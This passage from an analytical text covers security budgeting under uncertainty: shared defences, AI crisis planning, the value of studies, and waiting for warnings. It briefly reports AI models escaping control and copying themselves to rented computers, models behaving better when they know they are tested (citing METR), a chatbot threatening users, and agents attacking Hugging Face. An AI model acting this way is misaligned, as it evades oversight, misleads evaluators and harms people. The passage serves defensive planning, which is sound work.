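So far, we have assumed that each dollar in the worked budget helps against only one threat. Many real defences help against several, and the planner can use the test to find them. The planner enters each defence as a separate item, removes them one at a time, and sees which removals make the plan fail in the most futures.

Suppose Threat A is ransomware and Threat B is an attack by AI agents that have escaped control. Patching closes software flaws that either attacker could use. Access controls limit what a misbehaving agent or someone with a stolen password can reach. Backups restore data no matter who destroyed it. Monitoring can reveal both kinds of intrusion, and an incident-response team can isolate the affected computers before it knows who is responsible.

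Suppose a dollar spent on these shared defences does as much as 70 cents spent on A plus 70 cents spent on B. Spending the whole $6 million on them would meet the board's target as long as the loss from B is no more than $36 million, compared with $24.4 million for the best split without them. The remaining loss would be $3.27 million if B's loss is $1 million and $22.3 million if it is $100 million. Shared defences can therefore make up for most of what the planner doesn't know about B's loss, since a planner who knew it but had no shared defences would still face remaining losses of at least $3.13 million and $24.5 million in those two cases.

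Shared defences are worth buying in this example if a dollar spent on them protects against each threat more than 50 cents spent on that threat alone would. If the protection is the same, they only match the equal split. The organisation may also run out of good shared defences to buy. If it could usefully spend only $2 million on them, the most tolerant plan would add $1.35 million for A alone and $2.65 million for B alone, and would meet the target up to $29 million.

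The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for this kind of spending in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they doubt that anyone can give useful probabilities for an AI catastrophe. They therefore want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Someone who uses AI to write malicious software still has to get it past email filters and patched computers, so strengthening those defences helps regardless of which model the attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile by creating single points of failure. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the related point that real-world barriers help determine whether a new AI capability favours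 attackers.

Resilience is appealing because it is useful now, even if the speculative threat never arrives. But it assumes that society can recover from the first serious failure, and some AI risks might not allow that. Stopping an AI system that had copied itself to rented computers could require people with the training and legal powers to shut down data centres. These preparations have little use now. A planner who bought only shared defences could also be wrong about what they do. If the $6 million of shared defences had no effect on B, the organisation would meet its target only if the loss from B were $6.9 million or less.

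### Plans for AI crises

Governments can already use capability-based planning to look for preparations that are useful in many emergencies. Planners start with a varied set of scenarios and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. Planning for the most likely scenario can fail, as it did when Britain prepared for a pandemic. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19.

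In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to four AI threats: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios within each threat in three ways, including whether anyone intended the harm. They asked whether each government capability would be relevant, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects.

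Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, the highest share. The capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all forms of containment, covering computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. This supports the objection to relying on resilience alone, because the most widely useful preparations were not the ones that stopped the worst crises.

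Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, the smooth curve in the worked budget is misleading for these threats. A government that bought 11 of the 12 might get almost no protection until it bought the last.

These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and relied on its members' judgement rather than simulations. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that their method ranks capabilities but doesn't determine how much money each should get.

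*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) analyses what happens after prevention fails. AI companies' safety policies specify when a company will restrict its own model, but rarely how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together. One neglected scenario is a model that escapes but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Mengesha proposes a registry in which each organisation would file its planned response to a common set of scenarios, so that a public body could find gaps and conflicts. The argument is conceptual, again with no simulation. Mengesha accepts that prevention still has the higher expected value against existential risk, but thinks an extra dollar may achieve more if spent on response, because so few people have worked on it.

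Sarma and colleagues' RAND report likewise plans for AI without settling when artificial general intelligence will arrive. It reviews existing forecasts and uses argument rather than simulation to sort policies by the timelines they suit. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful on any timeline. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense mainly if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest timelines, even many of the broadly useful preparations would not be ready in time.

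All three works use the idea of planning for many futures, but none carries out RAND's full test, which would require a model of how spending changes the losses in each future. Gan's model of safety computing comes closer because it compares fixed shares across 13 assumptions about how safety research works.

### Whether counting futures hides probabilities

A plan's success rate depends on which futures the analyst simulates. The equal split meets the $10 million target in 23% of futures if the analyst spaces B's possible losses evenly from $1 million to $100 million, and in 69% if the analyst spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale.

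The choice of futures can also change which plan comes first. Suppose the analyst uses the logarithmic scale and sets A's loss at $24 million in some of the futures. The equal split then succeeds more often than the $2.58 million/$3.42 million split if those futures make up more than about 16% of the total, and less often if they make up less. An analyst who ranks plans by counting successes therefore treats the simulated futures as equally likely, even after refusing to give probabilities.

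Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the agency's list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. They admit that leaving their own scenarios unweighted has a similar effect, because threats that appear in more scenarios count for more.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) consider a possible reply in *Tough enough?*. Instead of counting futures, a planner could count the probability distributions under which a plan has an acceptable expected result. If the evidence doesn't single out one distribution as correct, counting them isn't the same as giving each a probability of being true. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this reply will persuade people, and it can't justify counting futures, since exactly one future will happen.

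The objection matters less when the test is used to search for failures, because a planner can improve a plan without trusting its simulated success rate. Lempert and colleagues added the safety valve because they had found one future in which their plan was disastrous, and the improvement didn't depend on how many such futures they had simulated.

Mogensen and Thorstad also offer a qualified defence of "robust satisficing", which means choosing the plan that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. A plan that is optimal under someone's best guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Maxmin avoids that mistake but ranks plans only by how they do under the most pessimistic probabilities, while robust satisficing also takes moderate ones into account.

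They compare the choice to an election. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If a second version of the combined policy joins the ballot, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this. Similarly, counting how often each budget split is the best one penalises splits that have close rivals, such as $2.58 million and $2.37 million for A, but counting how often each is good enough does not penalise them.

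This advantage depends on a fixed standard, such as the board's $10 million. Lempert and colleagues usually measure success by regret, which can change when someone adds an option. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard for catastrophes in particular. If nobody could have prevented a disaster that made the planet uninhabitable, every plan would have zero regret, but the disaster would still be a catastrophe.

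A fixed standard doesn't distinguish between a plan that leaves $9.9 million of loss and one that leaves $5 million. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners could use the test as a minimum requirement, then use other criteria to choose among the plans that pass. They draw no firm conclusion about the rule as a whole, which is too new to have a track record in long-term policy, and they think another voting method with no pass mark might be better.

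## How much to spend on finding out

So far the organisation has planned around Threat B's range of $1 million to $100 million a year, but it could pay for a study to narrow that range. The study is worth buying only if at least one possible result would change how the budget is split. If the planner would spend $4.12 million on B whatever the study found, it is worth nothing to this budget, even if its findings are correct.

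### The value of a perfect answer

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, give the standard definitions, which they used to decide what further data would most improve estimates of HIV prevalence. Let ℓ(*d*, θ) be the loss that remains if the planner chooses split *d* and the truth is θ. The expected value of perfect information is

min over *d* of E[ℓ(*d*, θ)] − E[min over *d* of ℓ(*d*, θ)].

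The first term is the expected loss from the best split the planner can choose now. The second is the expected loss if the planner could learn θ before choosing. No study of θ can be worth more than the difference.

If B's two possible losses are equally likely, the best split a planner can choose without knowing which is correct leaves an expected loss of $15.42 million. A planner who knew which was correct could reduce the expected loss to $3.13 million in one case and $24.5 million in the other, an average of $13.81 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $1.61 million a year.

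That is the most the organisation should pay if the money comes from elsewhere. If it comes out of the $6 million, the study leaves less for defence. The average loss after a study costing $*c* million is then $110.5/(8 − *c*) million, which reaches $15.42 million when *c* is 0.83. The organisation should therefore pay at most $0.83 million, about half as much.

A planner who won't give odds can still set a ceiling on spending to find out. Over the range of odds considered, perfect information is worth the most, $1.84 million, when the $100 million loss has about a 30% chance. This maximum equals the largest regret under the minimax-regret split.

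### The value of an imperfect study

Real studies can be wrong. If *y* is the study's result, the expected value of sample information is

min over *d* of E[ℓ(*d*, θ)] − E[min over *d* of E[ℓ(*d*, θ) | *y*]],

where the last term is the average loss when the planner chooses the best split after seeing each result. Subtracting the study's cost gives its net benefit.

Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whichever loss is true. If it indicates a loss of $100 million, the planner gives that figure an 80% chance, spends $4.53 million on B and expects a loss of $20.98 million. If it indicates a loss of $1 million, the planner gives the high figure a 20% chance, spends $3.26 million on B and expects a loss of $9.16 million. The two results are equally likely, so the expected loss averages $15.07 million and the study is worth $0.35 million.

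| How often the study is right | Spend on B if it points to $1m | Spend on B if it points to $100m | Value if paid for separately | Most to pay from the $6m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $3.91m | $4.28m | $0.03m | $0.02m |
| 80% | $3.26m | $4.53m | $0.35m | $0.18m |
| 90% | $2.62m | $4.63m | $0.71m | $0.37m |
| 100% | $0.60m | $4.71m | $1.61m | $0.83m |

A study that is right 80% of the time has only about a fifth of the value of a perfect one, because the planner can't safely move much money based on its results. It may therefore be better to spend money improving a fairly good study than adding a weak second one.

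Weak studies are worth even less when the budget can't change smoothly. Suppose contracts force the organisation to choose between the equal split and the maxmin split. At even odds it prefers the maxmin split, and by the earlier calculation it would switch only if the chance of the $100 million loss fell below 39%. A study that is right 60% of the time can lower that chance only to 40%, so it can't change the choice and is worth nothing.

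### Choosing which question to ask

The same method can be used to compare the value of answering different questions. If A's loss might be $12 million or $20 million instead of $16 million, learning which would be worth only about $60,000, because the best split would barely change. Organisations often pay to refine numbers they already have, but here that would be a poor use of money.

Learning about the defences can be worth more than learning about the threat. If B's defences have a 50% chance of working as assumed and a 50% chance of doing nothing, finding out which is true is worth $1.33 million, while finding out the size of B's loss is worth $1.14 million. A planner in this position should test the defences first.

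These calculations don't include the value of discovering a threat that nobody has considered, because that threat isn't in the model. Suppose there is a Threat C, with the same loss and curve as Threat A, that the planner doesn't know about. Discovering it and dividing the budget three ways would cut the expected loss by about $6.1 million, nearly four times the value of knowing everything about B. Even a 10% chance of such a discovery would be worth more than the study that is right 80% of the time. This is a good argument for the scenario writing that Carpenter and colleagues propose, and for their advice to analyse several kinds of risk in parallel.

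### Delay and expiry

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives and how long it stays true. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of whether a bladder test before surgery is worth its cost, reduces the value of further research by the money spent on it and the loss from delay in acting on the answer.

AI systems change quickly, so findings about them can quickly go out of date. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 interviews that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed even between the company's recorded updates. After about five weeks, uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they saw around any update. The five-week figure is imprecise because it depends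 on a few sudden changes, and another agent might change faster or slower.

If a perfect answer about Threat B stayed correct for only five weeks, it would be worth about $0.15 million instead of $1.61 million, and only if the organisation could move money at once. An organisation that could move money only in its annual budget couldn't use the answer.

Zhang and Esposito also derive how often to repeat a test. If each test costs *c*, and each week without one adds *k* to the expected weekly loss, the best interval is roughly √(2*c*/*k*) weeks. For a $20,000 test and a *k* of $400, that is ten weeks. If the system drifts four times as fast, *k* rises to $1,600 and the interval falls to five weeks.

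Scores from repeated tests are comparable only if reviewers apply the same standard. One reviewer in the study scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another. When the stricter reviewer joined, the average score stayed almost flat, although the agent had improved by about 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Zhang and Esposito recommend having reviewers overlap, and they treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer.

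### What an organisation can buy

The table gives rough timings for four common purchases.

| Purchase | Budget decision it could change | When results arrive | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Whether to buy safeguards against a particular AI ability | Hours for automated tests, months for an outside assessment | Until the model or its tools change |
| Incident reporting | How frequent a threat is, and so its share of the budget | Months or years | Years for accidents, less for attacks |
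| Forecasting | When to start slow projects, and when to review the split | Weeks or months | Until the next major advance |
| Threat intelligence | Which systems to protect now | Hours or days | Until attackers change their methods |

Capability evaluations have become expensive, but not by the standards of a defence budget. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, using software that cut the time from weeks to hours. But one run per task doesn't show whether a system is reliable. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. It cites a benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed eight times in a row.

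If the organisation paid for such a study of Threat B from its $6 million, the study would need to be right about 65% of the time to break even at $40,000, and about 88% of the time at $320,000. Few evaluations can support a claim to be that accurate about expected losses. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that benchmarks can overestimate an agent's ability when it excels at a test without acquiring the underlying skill, and underestimate it when the agent fails for incidental reasons. It recommends adding long, complex real-world tasks, although critics may dismiss them as unscientific.

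Evaluators also struggle to keep their tests hard enough. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best systems within two years. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even its expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy by early 2026. METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers had also become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up.

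A reassuring result may be the least trustworthy kind, because AI systems typically know when they are being tested and can behave better as a result, according to METR. Outside evaluators may also have too little time and access to find a problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, from using a model with minimal information about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. A buyer should ask which level the evaluator had.

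In the worked budget, a test that never raises a false alarm but misses half of the dangerous cases would be worth $0.23 million. If it found nothing, the planner should still put the chance of the $100 million loss at one in three and cut B's spending by only $0.37 million.

Outside assessments of a whole company take longer than benchmarks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two earlier rounds of risk assessment in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. Assessments of that length are quick enough for an annual budget, but the developer may release a new model before the report is ready.

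Incident reporting is the main way to turn a speculative threat into a measured one. An organisation can record its own near misses cheaply, but it will rarely have enough of them to estimate how often a rare disaster happens, so it needs other organisations' records too. Those organisations may not want to share them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. By the paper's count, only one of seven jurisdictions, the European Union, had enacted a requirement for AI developers to report serious incidents as of February 2025.

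Forecasting is cheap, but forecasts can change a lot. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. They add that changing the wording of such a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A planner who adjusted the budget to match each survey would mostly be reacting to noise.

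Sarma and colleagues think forecasts are more useful when they depend on a choice. A planner can't tell from a 20% chance of disaster whether a safeguard would lower that chance, so it is better to forecast the chance with the safeguard and without it. Sarma and colleagues also recommend tracking indicators that would prompt a review, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks.

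Threat intelligence, such as reports on which companies criminals are targeting, mostly helps with measured threats. In the earlier bank example, knowing that criminals would attack the payments system would be worth $0.29 million, but only if they didn't notice the bank's response and switch to the records system. Intelligence about an attacker who can adapt is therefore more useful for quick, temporary measures than for dividing the annual budget.

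### How much evidence a rule should need

Governments face a similar choice when deciding whether to act on AI risks or wait for more evidence. Casper and colleagues describe a broad group of politicians, academics and investors who want AI policy to rest on evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI safety bill that year.

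This standard guards against acting too early, one side of the evidence dilemma, but its supporters want governments to do more than wait. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, model evaluation and research into how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. By 2025 supporters of evidence-based policy were proposing incentives to test models before release, legal protection for outside researchers, and plans for how governments will respond to particular findings.

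Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting it. Companies decide what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a record of success can hide a coming failure. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with campaigns in which the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years.

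Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Food law has both, since it bans some ingredients and requires nutrition labels. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. As of February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully met only one, by setting up an AI institute.

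Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that a government that demands records of harm before it requires anyone to keep them may never get them. They are less convincing when they call the downside of registering too many companies practically negligible, because some of their 15 goals would require much more than paperwork. An independent risk assessment can be expensive, and the cost would be harder for a small developer to bear than for a large one. Governments should therefore judge each process rule as they would a study, by whether its results could change a later decision enough to justify the cost.

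Security chiefs can make the same mistake as governments by waiting for evidence of harm before they pay to look for it. A company that doesn't monitor its AI agents has no good way to record the harm they cause.

### Who pays for evidence, and when to stop

A single organisation will often buy too little evidence because others benefit from it too. *The Cost-Effectiveness and Value of Information of Three Influenza Vaccination Dosing Strategies* makes this point about medicine, where research to guide one patient's treatment can guide everyone else's. If 20 organisations face the same Threat B, a perfect answer is worth about $32 million a year to the group, but none should pay more than $1.61 million for it alone. A $5 million study would be well worth funding jointly, even though no single organisation would fund it.

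Governments and foundations can fill this gap, though Casper and colleagues cite research finding that governments often underinvest in evidence too. Sharing results would also help. According to Hugging Face, AI companies, academics, auditors and journalists pay separately for overlapping tests because most of them publish a single score instead of detailed results others could reuse. But some results, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, should stay private.

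The opposite mistake is to keep studying a threat to avoid deciding what to do about it. Suppose the organisation spends a year studying Threat B and puts all $6 million into A until the results arrive. Its expected loss that year is $52.8 million instead of $15.4 million. A perfect answer would save $1.61 million a year afterwards, so it would take 23 years to make up for the delay. The organisation should fund the best uninformed split during the study.

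The organisation should also decide in advance what each result would change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting AI evaluations in which evaluators state which decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, because thresholds are hard to specify and AI systems have already crossed many without much change in policy. The organisation can allow for this by writing down a provisional split for each result and a decision date, and explaining any departure from the plan. If nobody can name a result that would change the split, the organisation should cancel the study and spend the money on defence.

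## Building defences now or after a warning

An organisation can hold its money and learn more about a threat without a study, as developers release new AI models and other organisations report attacks. Threat B could strike in any year, so a year without defences risked heavy losses. Waiting is more attractive when a threat has not yet arisen and may give some warning first.

### What waiting is worth

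In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as developing wild land. Suppose a government can sell a valley to a mining company for $10 million. As a nature reserve the valley would be worth either nothing or $18 million, with even odds, and a survey will show which next year. The reserve is worth $9 million on average, so a government that ignored the survey would sell now. If it waits for the survey, it will sell for $10 million half the time and keep an $18 million reserve the other half, an average of $14 million. The extra $4 million is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

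Both building a defence now and waiting for a warning can have irreversible consequences. Money spent on a specialised safeguard is lost if the threat never arises. Waiting preserves the choice of how to spend that money, but may lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

For example, an organisation might face a threat that has a 20% chance of arising and would cost it $30 million. A defence costs $3 million and would avert 80% of the loss. If the organisation builds the defence now, it pays $3 million and still has a 20% chance of losing $6 million, so its expected cost is $4.2 million. If it never builds the defence, its expected cost is $6 million.

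If it waits, the result depends on *q*, the chance that a threat on its way gives enough warning to build the defence. With a timely warning, the organisation pays $3 million and loses $6 million. Without one, it loses $30 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

0.2 × [9*q* + 30(1 − *q*)] = 6 − 4.2*q*.

Waiting is cheaper on average than building now only if *q*, the chance of a timely warning if the threat arises, is above 43%. Waiting saves $3 million in the 80% of cases where the threat never arises, but costs an extra $21 million whenever the threat arises without a timely warning.

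More generally, if *p* is the chance of the threat, *D* the loss, *e* the share of it that the defence averts and *C* the cost of the defence, waiting wins when

*q* > (*peD* − *C*)/[*p*(*eD* − *C*)].

| Chance of the threat | Loss if it arises | Expected cost of building now | Waiting wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $30m | $3.75m | 0% |
| 20% | $30m | $4.20m | 43% |
| 50% | $30m | $6.00m | 86% |
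| 20% | $300m | $15.00m | 95% |

If the loss is $300 million, an organisation should wait only if it's almost sure of a timely warning. The threshold also rises if the organisation can reuse some of what it buys. If $1 million of the $3 million would be useful elsewhere when the threat doesn't arise, building now costs $3.4 million on average, and waiting is better only if *q* is above 62%.

Preparing now and building after a warning is often better than either building now or simply waiting. If *q* is 30%, waiting has an expected cost of $4.74 million. For $0.5 million, the organisation could choose a supplier, agree a price and train the staff who would install the defence. If this raises *q* to 80%, the expected cost, including the preparation, falls to $3.14 million. With the same rise in *q*, this plan would have a lower expected cost than building now as long as the preparation cost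 less than $1.56 million.

### When expected learning justifies acting sooner

Most planners can also choose how much to do now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general test for how expecting better information should affect that choice. The planner chooses an amount *x*, receives news, updates their probabilities to π and then chooses again. The best expected result from the second choice is *J*(*x*, π). The test depends on how ∂*J*/∂*x*, the value of a little more *x*, changes with π.

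- If ∂*J*/∂*x* is convex in π, expecting better information never lowers the best *x*.
- If it is concave, expecting better information never raises the best *x*.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

This works because better information spreads out the planner's later probabilities. A perfect test moves them to 0 or 1, and a useless one leaves them unchanged. Spreading out the probabilities raises the average of a convex function of them and lowers the average of a concave one.

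One of Epstein's examples is a firm that can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, but can't cancel an order. A machine ordered early saves the firm from paying the higher price if it later needs more equipment, but is worth less than that price if the firm already has too many. The value of an early machine is therefore concave in the firm's beliefs, and a firm that expects better information should order less now. In another example, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for roads and can't restore it afterwards, so expecting to learn more is a reason to pave less. Buying a specialised defence is like ordering the equipment, and leaving people exposed to permanent harm is like paving the farmland.

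Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, used a similar analysis to ask whether a society should use less of a possibly toxic substance now if it expects scientists to learn more about it. Any damage would depend on how much people had used in total. An organisation that uses more and more AI agents before it knows how dangerous they are faces a similar choice.

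Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better information justifies more prevention now only if people's prudence, *P*, is more than twice their risk aversion, *A*. Both depend on *v*, the benefit people get from consumption. Risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′. Prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. In the common case where *v*′ = *w*^(−γ) at consumption *w*, *A* is γ/*w* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*w*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100.

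The condition balances two effects. A society that will know more can respond better later, so it has less reason to worry now. But its exposure will also vary with what it learns, which makes the future less predictable and gives prudent people a reason to hold back now. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, the best early consumption fell from 10 units to 4 when people expected good information, and to below 2 when they also couldn't reverse their earlier exposure. With γ at 2, better information increased early consumption if exposure was reversible and had an ambiguous effect if it wasn't.

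Economists still disagree about how widely the argument for flexibility applies. Gollier and Treich think it has a weak economic basis because other effects interfere with it, while *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* presents results suggesting that it holds more widely than people recognise. A budget holder therefore can't justify delay or haste just by saying that more evidence is coming. The $3 million example is more useful because the board can debate how likely a warning is to come in time.

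### Comparing the warning time with the lead time

Cybersecurity is one of the few areas where researchers have measured something like a warning time. The most capable AI models are usually closed, so people can use them only through systems the developers control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reach similar abilities later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats that delay as time for defenders to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The delay was longer in simulated attacks on whole networks than on tests of individual skills, but AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

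The research group Epoch AI made a similar estimate in October. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160, between those of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

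A defender who treated the release of GPT-5.4 as a warning would have had less time than Epoch's estimate suggests. The estimate counts back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, about five months after GPT-5.4. Warning times may be shorter still for other abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on general benchmarks as of 3 December.

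Defenders made good use of one such delay. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users, so a defence's lead time has to include delivery. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered. With $1,000 of computing, the model could turn them into an attack that read files on the user's computer.

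Suppose an organisation expects five months' warning. Installing security updates takes it six weeks, introducing stronger log-ins takes four months, and replacing an old payments system takes 18 months. It can wait for the warning to start the updates and log-ins, but it has to start replacing the payments system 13 months before the warning arrives. If the board takes two months to approve any spending, waiting for the warning would also make the log-ins a month late.

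A planner can use the same comparison to estimate *q*. If every warning time from four to seven months is equally likely, a defence that takes 6.1 months has a 30% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes 4.6 months has an 80% chance. The $0.5 million preparation in the earlier example would therefore need to shorten the lead time by only a month and a half to make that difference. AISI's range of four to seven months reflects different tests, not equally likely outcomes, so a real planner would have to judge how likely each warning time is.

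The delay between closed and open-weight models gives no warning of what the closed models might do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at OpenAI, and nobody outside OpenAI had months to prepare for them.

### Spending that a trigger releases

A board can save approval time by deciding in advance what evidence it will need to release the money. AI developers' capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's, work the same way. Mengesha and colleagues compare these "if-then commitments" to tripwires, because nobody has to predict when a model will cross a threshold.

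A budget trigger should specify who measures what, how much money it releases and who may spend it. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A board could let the security chief spend $3 million without further approval if an outside tester reports that an open-weight model has completed that attack unaided.

A sensitive trigger catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. The table adds false alarms to the earlier example, for an organisation that has already paid $0.5 million for preparation. Each false alarm wastes the $3 million spent on the defence.

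| Plan | Chance of a timely warning | Chance of a false alarm if there is no threat | Expected cost if the loss is $30m | Expected cost if the loss is $300m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger | 50% | 5% | $4.52m | $36.92m |
| Moderate trigger | 80% | 20% | $3.62m | $23.06m |
| Sensitive trigger | 90% | 60% | $4.16m | $19.28m |
| Build now | – | – | $4.20m | $15.00m |

For the $30 million loss, the moderate trigger is best. For the $300 million loss, the sensitive trigger is the best of the three despite its many false alarms, but building now is better.

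Triggers can fail even when the warning arrives in time. Mengesha and colleagues note that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether anyone has crossed it, a problem that has also obstructed climate negotiations. AI developers publish very different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that one has been crossed. A company may also be tempted to keep going when its rivals do. A board can avoid some of these problems by naming an outside tester and having the money released automatically unless the board votes to stop it.

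A trigger for building defences can also depend on a list that omits the threat. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. If a defence takes three years to build and work starts only when the threat is listed, two years before it arrives, the defence will be finished a year too late.

The money may be gone when the organisation needs it. If there is an even chance that another department has already spent it, the expected cost of using the moderate trigger, assuming a $30 million loss, rises from $3.62 million to $5.06 million, and building at the start would have been better. The test can also stop working, for example if every new model passes it. The board should therefore set a date on which it will either release the money or choose a new test.

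### The security case for waiting

Security economists have a reasonable argument for letting attacks guide spending. Gordon and Loeb's model sets the best level of spending for a single period, and they considered timing in a 2003 paper with William Lucyshyn. They argued that a company may be acting rationally when it holds back part of its security budget until a breach occurs. They treated the ability to postpone a project as a real option, which, like a financial option, gives the holder the right to invest later but no obligation to do so. This option is worth more when the company is less sure of its losses, and a breach gives it information about them.

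When firms share what they know about security, one firm's breach can warn the others. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2015 study by Gordon and others, which found that such sharing gives firms less reason to defer investment.

Adam Barth and co-authors showed in 2010 that a defender who reacts to attacks can do nearly as well as one who plans ahead, even if the attacker knows the defender's strategy. The defender has to learn from the whole history of attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one. In a simplified version of their method, a company divides $6 million equally among four systems and gives each a weight of 1. Whenever criminals attack a system, the company multiplies that system's weight by 1.5 and divides the budget again in proportion to the weights. One attack on the payments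 system raises its share from $1.5 million to $2 million, and a second raises it to $2.57 million.

Barth and his co-authors compared their reactive defender with the best fixed plan anyone could have chosen in hindsight. Their upper limit on the average gap between the two shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gap is small after 100 rounds even if the defender began with no idea what attackers wanted.

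Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore reached a related conclusion with their "iterated weakest link" model, in which an attacker repeatedly strikes the easiest target and the defender isn't sure which one that is. For example, a company might have ten weak points that each cost $0.4 million to protect. Attackers would find only three worth exploiting, but the company doesn't know which. Protecting all ten costs $4 million. If the company instead protects each point after it is attacked, and each attack costs $0.5 million, attacks and protection together cost $2.7 million. Böhme and Moore also found that reacting becomes less attractive when later upgrades are expensive. If protecting a point after an attack costs $0.9 million instead of $0.4 million, the total rises to $4.2 million, which is more than protecting everything at the start.

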